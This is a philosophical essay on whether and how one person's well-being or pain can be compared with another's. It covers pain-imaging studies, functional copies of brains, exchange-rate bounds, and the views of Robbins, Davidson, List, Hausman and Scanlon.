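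Researchers often build a common scale into their analysis before they look for one in the brain. *Overstatement in happiness reporting with ordinal, bounded scale* (2016) describes an experiment in which 30 people reported how happy they were with sums of money they received, sometimes on a scale from 1 to 9 and sometimes using any whole number from zero up. The researchers then rescaled the answers so that everybody's ran from 1 to 9, and discarded answers so large that they would have squeezed all the others down towards zero. This was reasonable for comparing two ways of reporting happiness, but we can't use the rescaled numbers to find out whether one person was happier than another.

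### The same heat and different pain

Pain ought to be easier to compare, since researchers can apply the same heat to everyone's skin. In 2003 Robert Coghill and colleagues applied 49°C heat to the skin of 17 people, whose pain ratings ranged from about 1 to nearly 9 out of 10. The most sensitive people had more frequent and stronger activity than the least sensitive in several parts of the cortex, including the anterior cingulate. The two groups did not differ in the thalamus, which relays signals from the body to the cortex. The researchers took this as evidence that people who report more pain really feel more.

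A larger study in 2022 by Marie-Eve Hoeppli and colleagues, including Coghill, did not support this. They tested 101 people, whose pain ratings again varied widely. The scans were sensitive enough to detect small differences in the heat applied to the same person, but the researchers found no brain activity that matched the differences between people's ratings. The ratings weren't careless, because people who rated their pain higher also reported bigger changes when the heat rose slightly.

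Suppose Ann rates the heat at 8, Bo rates it at 3, and their scans look alike. If equal activity on a scan means equal pain, they feel the same pain and use the scale differently. If we instead assume that equal ratings mean equal pain, Ann feels far more pain because of something the scan didn't detect. This is quite possible, since each small cube of tissue in an fMRI image contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. A complete model of their brains would include whatever the scan didn't detect, but we would still have to decide which differences between Ann and Bo are differences in pain and which only affect how they describe it.

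In 2020, Elizabeth Losin and colleagues applied painful heat to African American, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white participants, and the African American participants reported more pain. The researchers measured the neurologic pain signature, a pattern of brain activity that Tor Wager and others had developed to detect physical pain in anyone's scan. The signature related heat to reported pain in much the same way in all the groups. The extra pain that African Americans reported was associated with activity in circuits connecting the frontal lobes to the striatum. Activity in these circuits was related to how much discrimination participants had experienced and how much they trusted the experimenter.

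An extrapolator that measured pain by the signature alone would give no extra weight to the African American participants' reports. If it included the other circuits, it would count those participants as suffering more from the same heat. The scans are the same either way, so the choice depends on whether pain from mistrust and past mistreatment is part of how much something hurts. I think it plausibly is, and a machine that left it out could do real harm, since many people in the United States already wrongly believe that black people are less sensitive to pain.

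## From identical brains to different ones

Even with the pain scans, we had to decide which differences between Ann's brain and Bo's are differences in pain. We don't have to decide this if their brains don't differ. Suppose an extrapolator finds that Bo's brain is an exact copy of Ann's, in the same state, and that their circumstances match too. Most people would say that Ann and Bo are equally well off. We can then change Bo's brain a little at a time and see where the exchange rate stops being obvious.

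### Two copies

Hedonists, preference theorists and objective list theorists can all agree about the copies. The same brain activity should produce the same pleasure. The copies have the same preferences and the same success in satisfying them, and they have the same friendships and knowledge. (Preference and list theories need the circumstances to match. On those theories, a copy of Ann whose friends secretly despise her could be worse off than Ann, even though their brains are alike.)

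We can also get k from the copies. Ann and Bo are equally well off whenever their situations match, so moving from one situation to another is worth as much to Bo as to Ann, and k is 1. So far we have assumed only that two people can't differ in well-being without differing in something else, so we haven't had to know which features of a brain matter.

Anyone who denies that exact physical copies have the same feelings would have to take Harsanyi's metaphysical problem seriously and think that feelings could differ without any physical difference. Even philosophers who think feelings are more than brain processes can accept that laws connect the two.

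A copy made of different material is more controversial. Chalmers argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that the material makes no difference. He defines a system's functional organization as the number of parts it has, the number of states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on outside inputs. He claims that two systems in corresponding states have exactly the same experiences if they have the same functional organization at a level fine enough to determine how they would behave.

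Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, each doing exactly what its neuron did. Suppose the final system feels nothing. Then feeling either vanishes all at once at some replacement, which would be unlike any known law of nature, or fades gradually. If it fades, someone partway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. Joe is rational and his brain processes everything as the original did, yet he is wrong about everything he feels. Chalmers grants that Joe may be logically possible, but thinks we have good reason to believe that minds don't work this way.

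Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, suggests that an experience may just be a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only neural tissue can have experiences, much as only H₂O can be water. Each added chip preserves the pattern but makes it less clear that the thing with the pattern is a brain. In the middle of the series, there is then no fact about whether Joe has the throbbing headache, but he definitely doesn't have a milder one. So on Mogensen's view, a silicon copy of Ann might feel nothing, but a half-silicon Ann would not feel half her pain.

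Even with perfect copies, it is unclear how many experiences to count. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states produce two experiences or only one. Agreeing that feelings depend entirely on physical states doesn't settle this. If there is only one experience, an extrapolator that adds Ann's pain to her copy's pain counts the same pain twice.

### Different tastes

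Now suppose Bo's brain differs from Ann's in one respect. Ann loves tea and is indifferent to coffee. In Bo's brain, the connections from these two flavors to the rest of the brain are swapped, so coffee affects him exactly as tea affects her.

It still seems right to set k at 1. A complete model would show that Bo with coffee is in the same state as Ann with tea, apart from the flavor. A preference theorist who ignores brain states can reach the same answer, because swapping "tea" and "coffee" in Ann's ranking gives Bo's. Any other rate would favor coffee drinkers or tea drinkers as such.

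Real differences in taste are rarely this simple. Olga's love of understanding and Neil's love of money are tied to different memories, habits and friends, and we can't turn one brain into the other by exchanging a few connections. Comparing their circumstances instead also fails, even if the extrapolator judges only that anyone with more of everything is better off than anyone with less. Pivato (2010) explains why in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, using a result by Pattanaik and Xu.

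Suppose only company and quiet matter. Ann prefers 2 units of company and 1 of quiet to the reverse, and Bo prefers the reverse.

1. Ann is better off with 2 of company and 1 of quiet than with 1.01 and 2.01, because she prefers it.
2. Ann with 1.01 and 2.01 is better off than Bo with 1 and 2, because she has more of both.
3. Bo is better off with 1 and 2 than with 2.01 and 1.01, because he prefers it.
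4. Bo with 2.01 and 1.01 is better off than Ann with 2 and 1, because he has more of both.

The ranking is circular, so we can't both respect each person's tastes and say that having a little more of everything always makes one person better off than another. In this example, we could avoid the circle by comparing Ann and Bo only when one of them has much more of both goods, and leaving closer cases unranked.

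### A signal ten times larger

Now suppose Ann and Bo have the same tastes, but the signal that represents value in Bo's brain is ten times as large as Ann's. The next stage in his brain divides it by ten, so he makes the same choices and says the same things as she does.

Behavior can't reveal the difference, even if we count how often people choose the option they value less. In a common model of choice, a person picks the better option more often when the gap in value is larger, and a number called sensitivity determines how much more often. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that multiplying all the values by a constant and dividing the sensitivity by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged.

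| | Ann | Bo |
|---|---|---|
| Value signal for the concert | 1 | 10 |
| Value signal for the film | 0.7 | 7 |
| Sensitivity | 5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of choosing the concert | **82%** | **82%** |

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a paper on inferring an agent's goals from its behavior, compares such a factor to counting money in cents instead of dollars. But an extrapolator with a complete model could see the larger signal directly, and would have to decide whether Bo gets ten times as much out of the concert or his brain just uses a larger signal for the same amount.

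Chalmers's principle favors cents. Functional organization, as he defines it, includes how states depend on one another, but not how large they are. If every level of Ann's signal has a counterpart in Bo's, with the same causes and effects, their brains have the same organization and so the same experiences. We can also adapt the story of Joe. Suppose we gradually turned up Bo's signal overnight, along with the division that cancels it. If his headache were ten times worse in the morning, he would still sincerely say it was no worse than the day before.

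This is less persuasive if Bo was born with the larger signal. He calls a headache 7 out of 10 because it is worse than most of his headaches, which could be true however bad they all are. He has never had Ann's headaches, so he isn't claiming anything about them when he rates his own.

Where the division happens in Bo's brain also matters. If it happens immediately, almost everything else in his brain is the same as in Ann's. But if it happens just before he speaks or moves, the large signal may first capture his attention, disturb his sleep and leave vivid memories. Bo would then be suffering more than Ann while appearing equally calm. With a complete model, we could distinguish these cases, and in the second we would have good reason to set k above 1. We still wouldn't have a reason to choose 10, because attention and memory needn't grow in proportion to the signal, and suffering needn't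 grow in proportion to either.

Bo's signal could also be larger because ten of his neurons do what one of Ann's does. His brain then has the same organization as hers if we treat each group of ten as one part, but not if we count single neurons. Two people can agree about every neuron and still disagree about k. Someone who thinks that ten copies of a circuit produce ten pains will set k at 10, and someone who thinks they produce one will set it at 1.

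A strict preference theorist should ignore the signal. Grilo (2026), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, summarizes Hausman's 1995 article of the same name, and Hausman called the summary accurate. Hausman argues that if well-being is only how fully people's preferences are satisfied, two people at the bottom of their rankings must be equally badly off, since neither has any satisfaction. Likewise, two people at the top must be equally well off. If we say that Ann's worst outcome is worse than Bo's, we are measuring something other than preference satisfaction. This leads to the zero-one rule, provided that each person's utilities have a maximum and a minimum.

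Hausman considers an objection based on an analogy with thermometers. Suppose chemists measured how hot a liquid is only by where its temperature falls between its freezing and boiling points. At 25°C, water is 25% of the way and ethanol about 72%, but the ethanol isn't hotter. He replies that the ethanol is hotter if "hotness" only means position within that range, and that the chemists need a better concept. He thinks the zero-one rule's implausible results are likewise a reason to give up the preference theory. But a better concept of well-being would have to specify whether the size of Bo's signal counts.

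### Bounds that widen

So far we have looked for a single value of k, but there may be only a range. Michael St Jules defends this view in a February 2024 post listed on the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Interpersonal comparisons of wellbeing*. According to St Jules, comparisons are vague, with tight bounds when two minds are similar and loose bounds, or none, when they are very different.

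Suppose Bo's brain is identical to Ann's except that it lacks a few of the neurons that make pain unpleasant. The same burn should hurt him no more than it hurts her, and at least as much as a very slightly milder burn would hurt her. His pain therefore lies between her pains from the two burns, though there may be no fact about exactly where. This argument needs only a modest bridging principle about which neurons add to the pain and roughly how much a few of them could affect it.

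We can reach a more different brain by making many small changes, but the vagueness accumulates. St Jules adds up amounts of unpleasantness, but multiplying is simpler for exchange rates. Suppose each change could raise or lower k by a factor of up to 1.05. After 14 changes, k could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2, and after 100, from about 1/130 to 130. The true range may be narrower, because some changes cancel out. For example, if we remove neurons and then put them back, k has to return to 1.

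One might object that if a single small change never makes two minds incomparable, no number of them can. The same reasoning leads to the paradox of the heap, in which adding one grain of sand never turns a few grains into a heap, so a million grains aren't a heap either. A similar dispute followed Grilo's post. Grilo argued that everything has at least a little moral value, because an infinitesimal change can't take something from no value to some. David Mathers replied that the paradox shows such arguments must go wrong somewhere, and that a man who is 5 feet 1 inch isn't even slightly tall.

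### Deciding with a range

A range of exchange rates is often enough to make a decision. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that economists had treated welfare as either fully comparable or not comparable at all, and described a continuum of assumptions in between. Under *partial comparability*, only some exchange rates are ruled out, and one option is better than another if its total welfare is higher at every remaining rate. If only one rate remains, this is ordinary utilitarianism. If every positive rate remains, an option is better only when it benefits somebody and harms nobody.

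Suppose one of Bo's units is worth between 0.5 and 2 of Ann's.

| | Net gain at k = 0.5 | Net gain at k = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gains 3, Bo loses 1 | +2.5 | +1 | **Better** |
| Ann gains 1, Bo loses 1 | +0.5 | −1 | **Unsettled** |
| Outcome x instead of y | +0.7 | −0.2 | **Unsettled** |

The last row is the original case, in which Ann gains 1 from x and Bo gains 0.6 from y. It is unsettled because 5/3 lies inside the range.

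An unsettled choice differs from a tie. If the policy in the second row were exactly neutral, raising Ann's gain to 1.1 would make it better than neutral. But even with that gain, the total at k = 2 is still negative.

A machine also can't choose arbitrarily every time a comparison is unsettled. It might first take 1 unit from Ann to give Bo 1, and later take 1 from Bo to give Ann 0.9. Each transfer is unsettled by itself, but together they leave Bo where he started and Ann 0.1 worse off. To avoid this, the machine could keep track of its earlier choices, or pick one rate within the range and keep to it.

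Pivato (2009) found in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that very weak assumptions about comparability can narrow the options considerably. His examples of public decisions that don't need precise comparisons include disaster relief and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

### Pivato's incomplete ordering

Sen's method takes a range as given. Pivato (2010) proposes a model that could supply one. He describes a person by a pair (ψ, φ), where ψ is a psychological state, perhaps the complete state of a brain, and φ is a physical state that includes health and wealth. The model ranks these pairs by how well off someone in them would be, but it can leave some pairs unranked. When two pairs have the same ψ, the ranking must match that person's own. However well or badly off one person is, there must be some physical state,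 possibly extreme, in which a second person would be at least as well off, and some physical state in which the second person would be no better off.

In one version, everybody's utility has the same zero, such as permanent unconsciousness, but the units may differ. The possible difference depends on the psychological distance d between two people. If Ann's utility is a positive number r, Bo is better off than Ann exactly when his utility is greater than

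c^d × r,

where c is a constant greater than 1. If c is 1.05 and d is 14, c^d is about 2, as it was after 14 small changes. When Ann is at 3, Bo is better off above about 6 and worse off below about 1.5, and in between the model doesn't rank them. If they are psychologically identical, d is 0 and the gap disappears.

Pivato gives two interpretations of the gap. One is that there is a complete ranking, but we don't know all of it. Coakley (2015) takes a view of this kind in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, treating the difficulty as one of knowledge. The other is that there is nothing more to know. Pivato compares this to asking which of two distant events happened first. In classical physics there is always an answer, even if we can't find it. But in special relativity, if light couldn't have traveled from either event to the other, neither happened before the other.

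*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) presents a problem for anyone who thinks some lives are incomparable. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if we improve the artist's life slightly. We toss a coin to decide how two people will live.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | One artist, one banker | The same, with the roles exchanged |
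| Second gamble | Two artists, both slightly improved | Two bankers |

The second gamble seems better because it gives each person an even chance of the banker's life or the improved artist's life, instead of the banker's or the ordinary artist's. Yet no outcome of the second gamble is better than any outcome of the first. Tarsney and colleagues treat this as a reason to think that the lives are comparable. They add that believers in incomparability could most naturally reply by denying that a better gamble must have some better outcome, especially if they think it is indeterminate which of several complete rankings is correct.

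A range of exchange rates works well on that interpretation. Whatever number we assign to the banker's life, the second gamble's expected total is higher by the amount of the improvement. An extrapolator should therefore evaluate whole gambles at each rate in the range, instead of comparing their outcomes one by one.

### Whether a better model would narrow the bounds

Some of the doubt about k is ordinary ignorance, which a better model would remove. Suppose the extrapolator starts with a range from 0.5 to 2 because it doesn't know whether Bo is more sensitive than Ann or just complains more. If it learns that he just complains more, it might lower the upper bound to 1.5, and outcome x would then have the larger total at every remaining rate.

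But a better model can also widen the range of possible values for k. Before scanning Bo's brain, the extrapolator might think he was much like Ann. If it then finds a signal ten times as large as hers, it has to consider values that it had no reason to consider before.

Whether the vagueness would survive a perfect model depends on comparisons between very similar minds. Pivato supposes that people can compare themselves accurately with minds close to their own, such as their past and future selves. He then joins these local comparisons into a ranking of everyone. This method can fail if the minds form a ring. For example, there could be four types of people, each of whom would be better off as the next type even with one unit less of some good, with type 1 following type 4. Type 1 with 9 units would then be worse off than type 2 with 8, type 2 with 8 worse off than type 3 with 7, type 3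 with 7 worse off than type 4 with 6, and type 4 with 6 worse off than type 1 with 5. Joining these comparisons implies that type 1 would be better off with 5 units than with 9.

Pivato proves that the comparisons are consistent overall if they agree wherever they overlap and there are enough intermediate minds to shrink any such ring, step by step, to a single point. If each state of one mind also has an exact equivalent in every neighboring mind, the resulting ranking is complete. People who think that distant minds are only vaguely comparable must reject one of these conditions. St Jules rejects the claim that these equivalents are exact, arguing that there may be no fact about precisely how much difference a few neurons make. We could use a perfect model to identify the missing neurons, but not to remove this vagueness.

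The bounds also depend on choices that the model doesn't settle. If we set Pivato's c at 1.02 instead of 1.05 and keep the psychological distance at 14, k lies between about 0.76 and 1.32, and x is better than y. We can't learn which value of c to use from Ann's or Bo's brain, and someone also has to decide how to measure psychological distance.

Pivato's other ways of getting a ranking have the same difficulty. We could collect several imperfect measures of well-being, or appoint a jury, and accept only the comparisons that all of them support. (Majority support isn't enough, because it can produce circular rankings.) But somebody has to choose the measures or the jurors. The common units that Caradonna and Raines derive from preferences rule out nearly all ways of assigning utilities to people, but someone may still have to choose among several.

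This objection is much stronger for some comparisons than for others. The policy that raises Ann's utility by 3 and lowers Bo's by 1 is better as long as the upper bound on k is below 3, so people who would set quite different bounds can agree on it. In the choice between x and y, even a small disagreement matters, because x is better if the upper bound is 1.6 but the choice is unsettled if it is 1.7.

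## Facts to be found or conventions to be chosen

Suppose we know that the exchange rate between Ann's utility and Bo's is between 0.5 and 2, and we still have to choose between x and y. Someone who then says we can't compare Ann's gain with Bo's may mean that there is a true rate but we can't know it, that there is no true rate, or that there is none until somebody chooses one.

Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, though nobody will ever know which. There is no such fact about Hamlet, because nothing in the play settles it. A director filming *Hamlet* could settle it for the film by choosing a wig, but would not have discovered anything about Shakespeare's character.

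The same evidence fits all three claims about k, so it is easy to slide from one to another. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes a passage in which Jevons seems to do so. Jevons says that one mind may, for all we know, be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that we could never discover this if the ratio were the same for every feeling. This assumes there is a difference to discover, but he then concludes that no common denominator of feeling seems possible, which sounds more like a denial that one exists.

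### Robbins and the Brahmin

Economists usually cite Robbins for the second claim, that there is no true rate. In his 1932 book on the nature of economics, he wrote that introspection doesn't let one person measure what is going on in another's mind, and that there is no way to compare different people's satisfactions. His reason is about what we can know, but his conclusion could mean either that we can't know the true rate or that there isn't one.

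In a 1938 article, Robbins recalled a story about an Indian official who tried to explain Bentham's utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin said it couldn't possibly be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could not think of any scientific demonstration to settle the disagreement. He concluded that economists who assume people have equal capacities for satisfaction are relying on an ethical principle, and should admit it. He didn't want them to give the principle up, and thought that political calculations that don't treat people as if they were equal are usually morally revolting.

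Robbins argued for the first claim and recommended something close to the third. His argument depends on which methods of demonstration are available, and a working hedonimeter would be a new method. The second claim is stronger, because if there is no true rate, no instrument could find one.

People's everyday confidence in interpersonal comparisons doesn't prove that there are facts behind them. Rossi's *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons* (2006) discusses an example by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which two children must share one can of soup. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while his sister Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to chowder. They agree to have the chowder, which shows that both believe Adam's preference is stronger. But as Rossi points out, people can hold such beliefs and use them to make decisions even if there is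 no fact that makes the beliefs true.

### What an interpreter has to assume

In *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values* (1986), the philosopher Donald Davidson argues that by the time we know what people desire, we already have a basis for comparing their desires. He first rejects two better-known accounts.

One account treats comparisons as value judgments. Davidson imagines a woman selling a house that two people want. She says the first wants it more, because he will pay more although their incomes are similar, and she sells it to him for that reason. Davidson thinks the talk of stronger desire adds nothing here, because she has simply treated a willingness to pay more as a reason to sell, and someone else might not. Davidson is looking for a basis for comparison that people don't choose with a decision in mind.

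The other account, Harsanyi's, treats comparisons as scientific hypotheses. Suppose one man will do a job for lower wages than another, and we explain this by saying he is stronger and so minds the work less. But if we double all of one man's utilities, the explanation is just as good and predicts the same behavior. Harsanyi says it is bad science to assume a hidden difference between people who seem alike. Davidson replies that there is no scientific reason to assume a hidden equality either, because neither assumption explains anything.

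Davidson's own account starts from how we work out what other people think. If someone tells us that pollux is a dread disease and castor is its cure, we have to assume he has many other beliefs about diseases, most of which we share, to take him to be talking about disease. If he seemed to think diseases were a kind of furniture, we would conclude he meant something else by "disease". Similarly, we take a belief to be about dogs because dogs cause it, as they cause our own beliefs about dogs. We can make sense of a disagreement only if we agree about much else.

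The same goes for desires, according to Davidson. To find out what Bo wants, we match his desires to our own as well as we can, and presume that similar causes lead him and us to value similar things. If our interpretation implied that he longed for burns and hunger and dreaded music and company, we would suspect that we had misunderstood him. So by the time we know what Bo wants, we have already related his desires to our own. Nobody chooses this basis for comparison, and it doesn't depend on any view about fairness. Davidson adds that it doesn't give us a formula for deciding hard cases, and that we shouldn't expect one.

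The philosopher Ruth Weintraub replied in 1998 that interpreting people doesn't enable us to compare how strong their preferences are. According to Gandjour, she thinks Davidson's argument only forces us to assume that everyone's utilities cover the same interval. Freeman's AI made the same assumption with its range from 0 to 1, which could be programmed in without interpreting anyone.

Weintraub's reply seems right about the argument as it stands. An interpreter who matches only what people want, and in what order, can't rule out doubling all of Bo's utilities.

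Davidson's defenders could say that we also have to match the strengths of preferences. Gandjour describes a later proposal by Rossi, in which we interpret people by assuming they would form the same preferences we would in the same circumstances, apparently with the same strength. We could then judge how much Bo wants a coat by how much we would want one if we were as cold as he is. Gandjour objects that this covers only people in the same circumstances, but we usually want to compare people in different circumstances.

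An interpreter may also have to assume something that isn't true. Rossi (2011), in *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thinks Davidson's original argument fails because of an objection Barry Stroud made in 1968. Stroud objected that arguing that something must be true because we couldn't think or speak as we do without it shows at most that we have to believe it. Rossi therefore defends a more modest conclusion, that we can be justified in our beliefs about whose preference is stronger, at least if justification depends on a person's own perspective. That may be enough for Adam and Eve to choose a soup, but it doesn't imply that a true k exists.

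An interpretation can fit everything a person does and still be wrong about how strongly they want things. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, imagines two women with similar lives. On Monday the first hates walking and hates running slightly less, while the second loves walking and loves running slightly more. During the week the first becomes gloomier, until she hates almost everything about as much as she always hated exercise. The second becomes happier, until almost everything delights her. By Friday they rank all their options the same way, with the same gaps between them, but the second woman wants each thing more than the first does.

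The women might at least describe their weeks differently. Williams therefore adds two men who have always been in the states the women are in on Friday. Neither man remembers a change, so they could make the same choices, and no interpretation based on choices alone could then distinguish them. Williams responds by counting felt pleasure and pain as evidence that an interpretation must fit, and by adding rules about how strongly it is rational to want something that feels a certain way. This would explain how one man wants things more than the other, but only if we can compare how things feel to them, as hedonic realism says we can.

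### Gavagai

Davidson hinted at a parallel between comparing utilities and translating a language, and List develops it using the work of the philosopher W. V. Quine. In Quine's example, the speakers of an unfamiliar language say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. With suitable changes to the translations of other words, both fit everything the speakers say and do. Quine concluded that no fact makes one translation correct rather than the other.

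List separates two parts of this conclusion. A claim is *underdetermined* if the evidence is consistent with it but doesn't imply it. It is *indeterminate* if, in addition, there is no fact about whether it is true. Quine thought that theories in physics are underdetermined by all possible observations but not indeterminate, because the world could still be one way rather than another, and that translation is both. In these terms, k is underdetermined if we can't know it, and also indeterminate if there is no k to know.

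List imagines that we have far more evidence than anyone does now. We know everybody's preferences among gambles, and we can measure some observable sign of utility, such as neural activity or facial expression, on one scale for everyone. Even then we would need a bridging principle, here the assumption that everybody converts utility into the sign in the same way.

List describes three attitudes to this assumption. A realist thinks it is true, perhaps because utility just is a certain physical state. A pragmatist adopts it because it is the simplest assumption, without claiming it is true. A skeptic sees no reason to adopt it. List argues that even if the skeptic is right that there is no fact here, comparisons may still be possible. People translate languages every day and understand one another well enough by following long-standing conventions. When another English speaker says "rabbit",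 we take it to mean rabbit. We could likewise take equal signs of utility to mean equal utility, unless we have a particular reason not to.

Rossi doubts that simplicity can show that there is a fact about how different people's utilities compare. Simplicity is a good practical reason to prefer one theory to another, but it is much less clear that it is evidence of what the world is like. He also doubts that the theory with comparable utilities is simpler. Both theories explain people's behavior by the same causes, and whether Ann's preference is as strong as Bo's isn't one of those causes, because it doesn't affect what either of them does.

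If we already believe there is a true rate for converting between people's utilities, it seems reasonable to treat simplicity as some evidence about it, as physicists do when two theories fit the same observations. If we believe there isn't one, simplicity can only help us settle on a convention. We need some other argument to decide whether a true rate exists.

Charity in Davidson's sense, the policy of interpreting other people as mostly reasonable by our own standards, may rule out more than simplicity does. Suppose someone claims that k is 1,000. Bo's annoyance at a late bus might then outweigh Ann's pain from a broken leg. But Bo sighs and goes on reading his newspaper, so attributing such a strong desire to him would be very strange. If charity applies to the strength of desires as well as their content, it therefore sets rough limits on k. Deciding whether k is above 5/3 would take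 much finer judgments about how much people ought to mind things.

List's other suggestion requires no evidence of utility beyond people's choices. We could pick two situations that we consider morally important, such as severe deprivation and having plenty, and stipulate that moving from one to the other is an equal gain for everyone. Together with people's preferences among gambles, this lets us compare units of utility between people. If we also stipulate that everyone is equally well off in each of the two situations, we can compare levels too. The situations needn't involve the same goods for everyone, because people may need different things to escape deprivation.

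Suppose that Ann's and Bo's utilities, on the scales we have used for them so far, are as follows.

| | Ann | Bo |
|---|---|---|
| Severe deprivation | −4 | −1 |
| A decent living | 2 | 3 |
| Plenty | 6 | 4 |
| **Gain from deprivation to plenty** | **10** | **5** |
| **Gain from deprivation to a decent living** | **6** | **4** |

If we count moving from deprivation to plenty as an equal gain for both, 5 of Bo's units are worth 10 of Ann's, so k is 2 and y has the larger sum, 1.2 to 1. If we instead count moving from deprivation to a decent living as the equal gain, k is 1.5 and x has the larger sum, 1 to 0.9. Both stipulations are sensible, and neither conflicts with anything we could learn about Ann or Bo. List acknowledges that the reasons for choosing such reference points are moral, not empirical.

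### Hausman's argument for the zero-one rule

In a 1995 article, Hausman argues that if well-being is the satisfaction of preferences and people's utilities have upper and lower limits, the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare how well off people are. On his view, a preference theorist is therefore not free to choose reference points.

1. On the preference theory, utility only records how high a situation comes in someone's ranking, and not how pleased they are.
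2. If we know only the order of people's preferences, we can compare just three positions, which are the top of a ranking, the bottom and somewhere in between. We can't measure a position by counting the options above and below it, because we can divide options as finely as we like, and there are infinitely many gambles.
3. Preferences among gambles let us measure distances within a ranking, but this helps only if the ranking has a top and a bottom. Without them, every position is infinitely far from both ends.
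4. If there is a top and a bottom, everyone at the bottom has no satisfaction and is equally badly off, and everyone at the top has complete satisfaction and is equally well off.
5. A person's well-being is therefore the fraction of the distance from bottom to top that they have reached, which is (U − worst)/(best − worst).

Hausman supports the fourth step by imagining that someone's preferences change. Suppose Bo has everything he wants. His preferences then become the same as Ann's, and his circumstances change so that he still has everything he wants. On the preference theory, he is as well off as he was before. But he now has Ann's preferences, so he must be as well off as Ann would be if she had everything she wanted. He must therefore have been as well off as that before the change too.

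Others had defended the zero-one rule as a fair way to treat everyone's preferences, but Hausman's argument doesn't rely on fairness. He agrees with Robbins that we can't compare people's satisfaction from the order of their preferences alone, but he thinks the limits of introspection have nothing to do with it. We want to compare how closely the world matches what each person prefers, so seeing directly into both minds wouldn't help.

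So a machine that knew Ann's and Bo's complete utility functions could calculate k by dividing the length of Ann's range by the length of Bo's, without having to study their feelings or make any choices.

Hausman doesn't recommend that anyone build this machine, because he finds the rule's results implausible. When Bob, who disliked the cookie-obsessed Alice, heard about an impossible outcome that he would love, the rule shrank his other values to a third of what they were. If those values measure well-being, the news alone made him much worse off. The rule also ranks people as worse off if they are good at imagining bliss and better off if they are good at imagining misery. Hausman argues that morality needs comparisons of well-being and that the preference theory can't supply acceptable ones. He concludes that well-being must be something other than preference satisfaction.

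The fourth step of the argument is the weakest. A full thimble and a full bucket are equally full but hold different amounts of water. Someone who thinks that desires can be stronger in one person than in another will say that complete satisfaction can also be greater in one person than in another. Hausman would answer, as he did with the thermometers, that this is a different concept from people's positions in their own rankings. He would be right, but a preference theorist may have meant this different concept all along. In Williams's example, the zero-one rule implies that on Friday the gloomy woman wants to go for a run just as much as the delighted one, which Williams takes to be plainly false.

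The bottom of a ranking is an even more doubtful point for comparing people. Hausman treats it as the point where a person has no satisfaction, but people in their worst possible situation have also had everything they dread happen to them. Gandjour describes a proposal by the philosopher Richard Bradley that sets zero at things a person is indifferent to and gives negative numbers to anything worse. On this scale, two people at the bottom of their rankings can have different negative numbers, so we can't conclude that they are equally badly off.

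In a note on Hausman's article, Weintraub argues that his case for his first premise, about which comparisons the preference theory allows, fails. She also argues that another of his premises, if correct, would undermine other plausible views of the good as well.

### Comparisons as moral judgments

If neither the evidence nor the preference theory supplies an acceptable rate, it may have to come from ethics, as Robbins thought. Peter Hammond and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended different versions of this view in essays for the 1991 collection *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*.

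We usually suppose that we should first find out who gains more and then decide what to do. On Hammond's approach, comparisons instead express the preferences of someone making an ethical decision. If such a person rightly chooses y over x, then k is above 5/3, because that is what it means to give Bo's gain more weight than Ann's. We can find the exact number by asking about gambles. Suppose the decision maker is indifferent between x for certain and a 5 in 6 chance of y, with neither Ann nor Bo gaining anything otherwise. Then

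1 = 5/6 × 0.6k,

so k is 2.

Scanlon thinks that the comparisons we need for moral arguments depend on judgments about which things are important in a life, not on how strongly people want them. In a 1975 article, he considers a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man's willingness to make this sacrifice doesn't give him as strong a claim to our help with the monument as he would have to our help in getting enough to eat.

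No exchange rate can make a utilitarian sum agree with Scanlon's view. Suppose the man's utility rises by 3 if he gets the monument and by 2 if he gets the food. Whatever exchange rate k we use, the monument counts for one and a half times as much as the food. If the food should count for more, no value of k is right. On Scanlon's view, the weight of a person's gain depends on what they gain, so a machine that knew everyone's utility function and had the perfect k would still get the man's case wrong.

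Both views seem to make comparisons useless as reasons. Utilitarians want to say that we should choose y because Bo gains more from it. If "Bo gains more" only means that we should choose y, it can't explain why we should. Davidson's objection to the woman selling her house is similar.

Scanlon can answer this better than Hammond can. We may judge in general that escaping hunger matters more than building monuments, and then use this judgment to decide cases we hadn't thought about when we made it. The general judgment is moral, but it can still be a reason for a particular decision. A comparison inferred from the decision it is supposed to justify can't be a reason for that decision. Hammond's comparisons are useful mainly for keeping decisions consistent, since a rate inferred from one decision has implications for others.

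It also doesn't follow from either view that we choose k. Some philosophers, including Davidson, think that moral judgments are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. In *The Objectivity of Values*, he argues that we have to share many values with other people before we can disagree with them about the rest. If he is right, and k depends on a moral judgment, there may be a correct value of k. We would look for it by moral argument, and a scan of Ann's and Bo's brains would be only part of the evidence.

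### Choosing a unit of length

Those who think we choose k might compare it to the meter. Another unit of length would have served equally well, yet nobody thinks that lengths are arbitrary or that we can't compare the heights of two doors.

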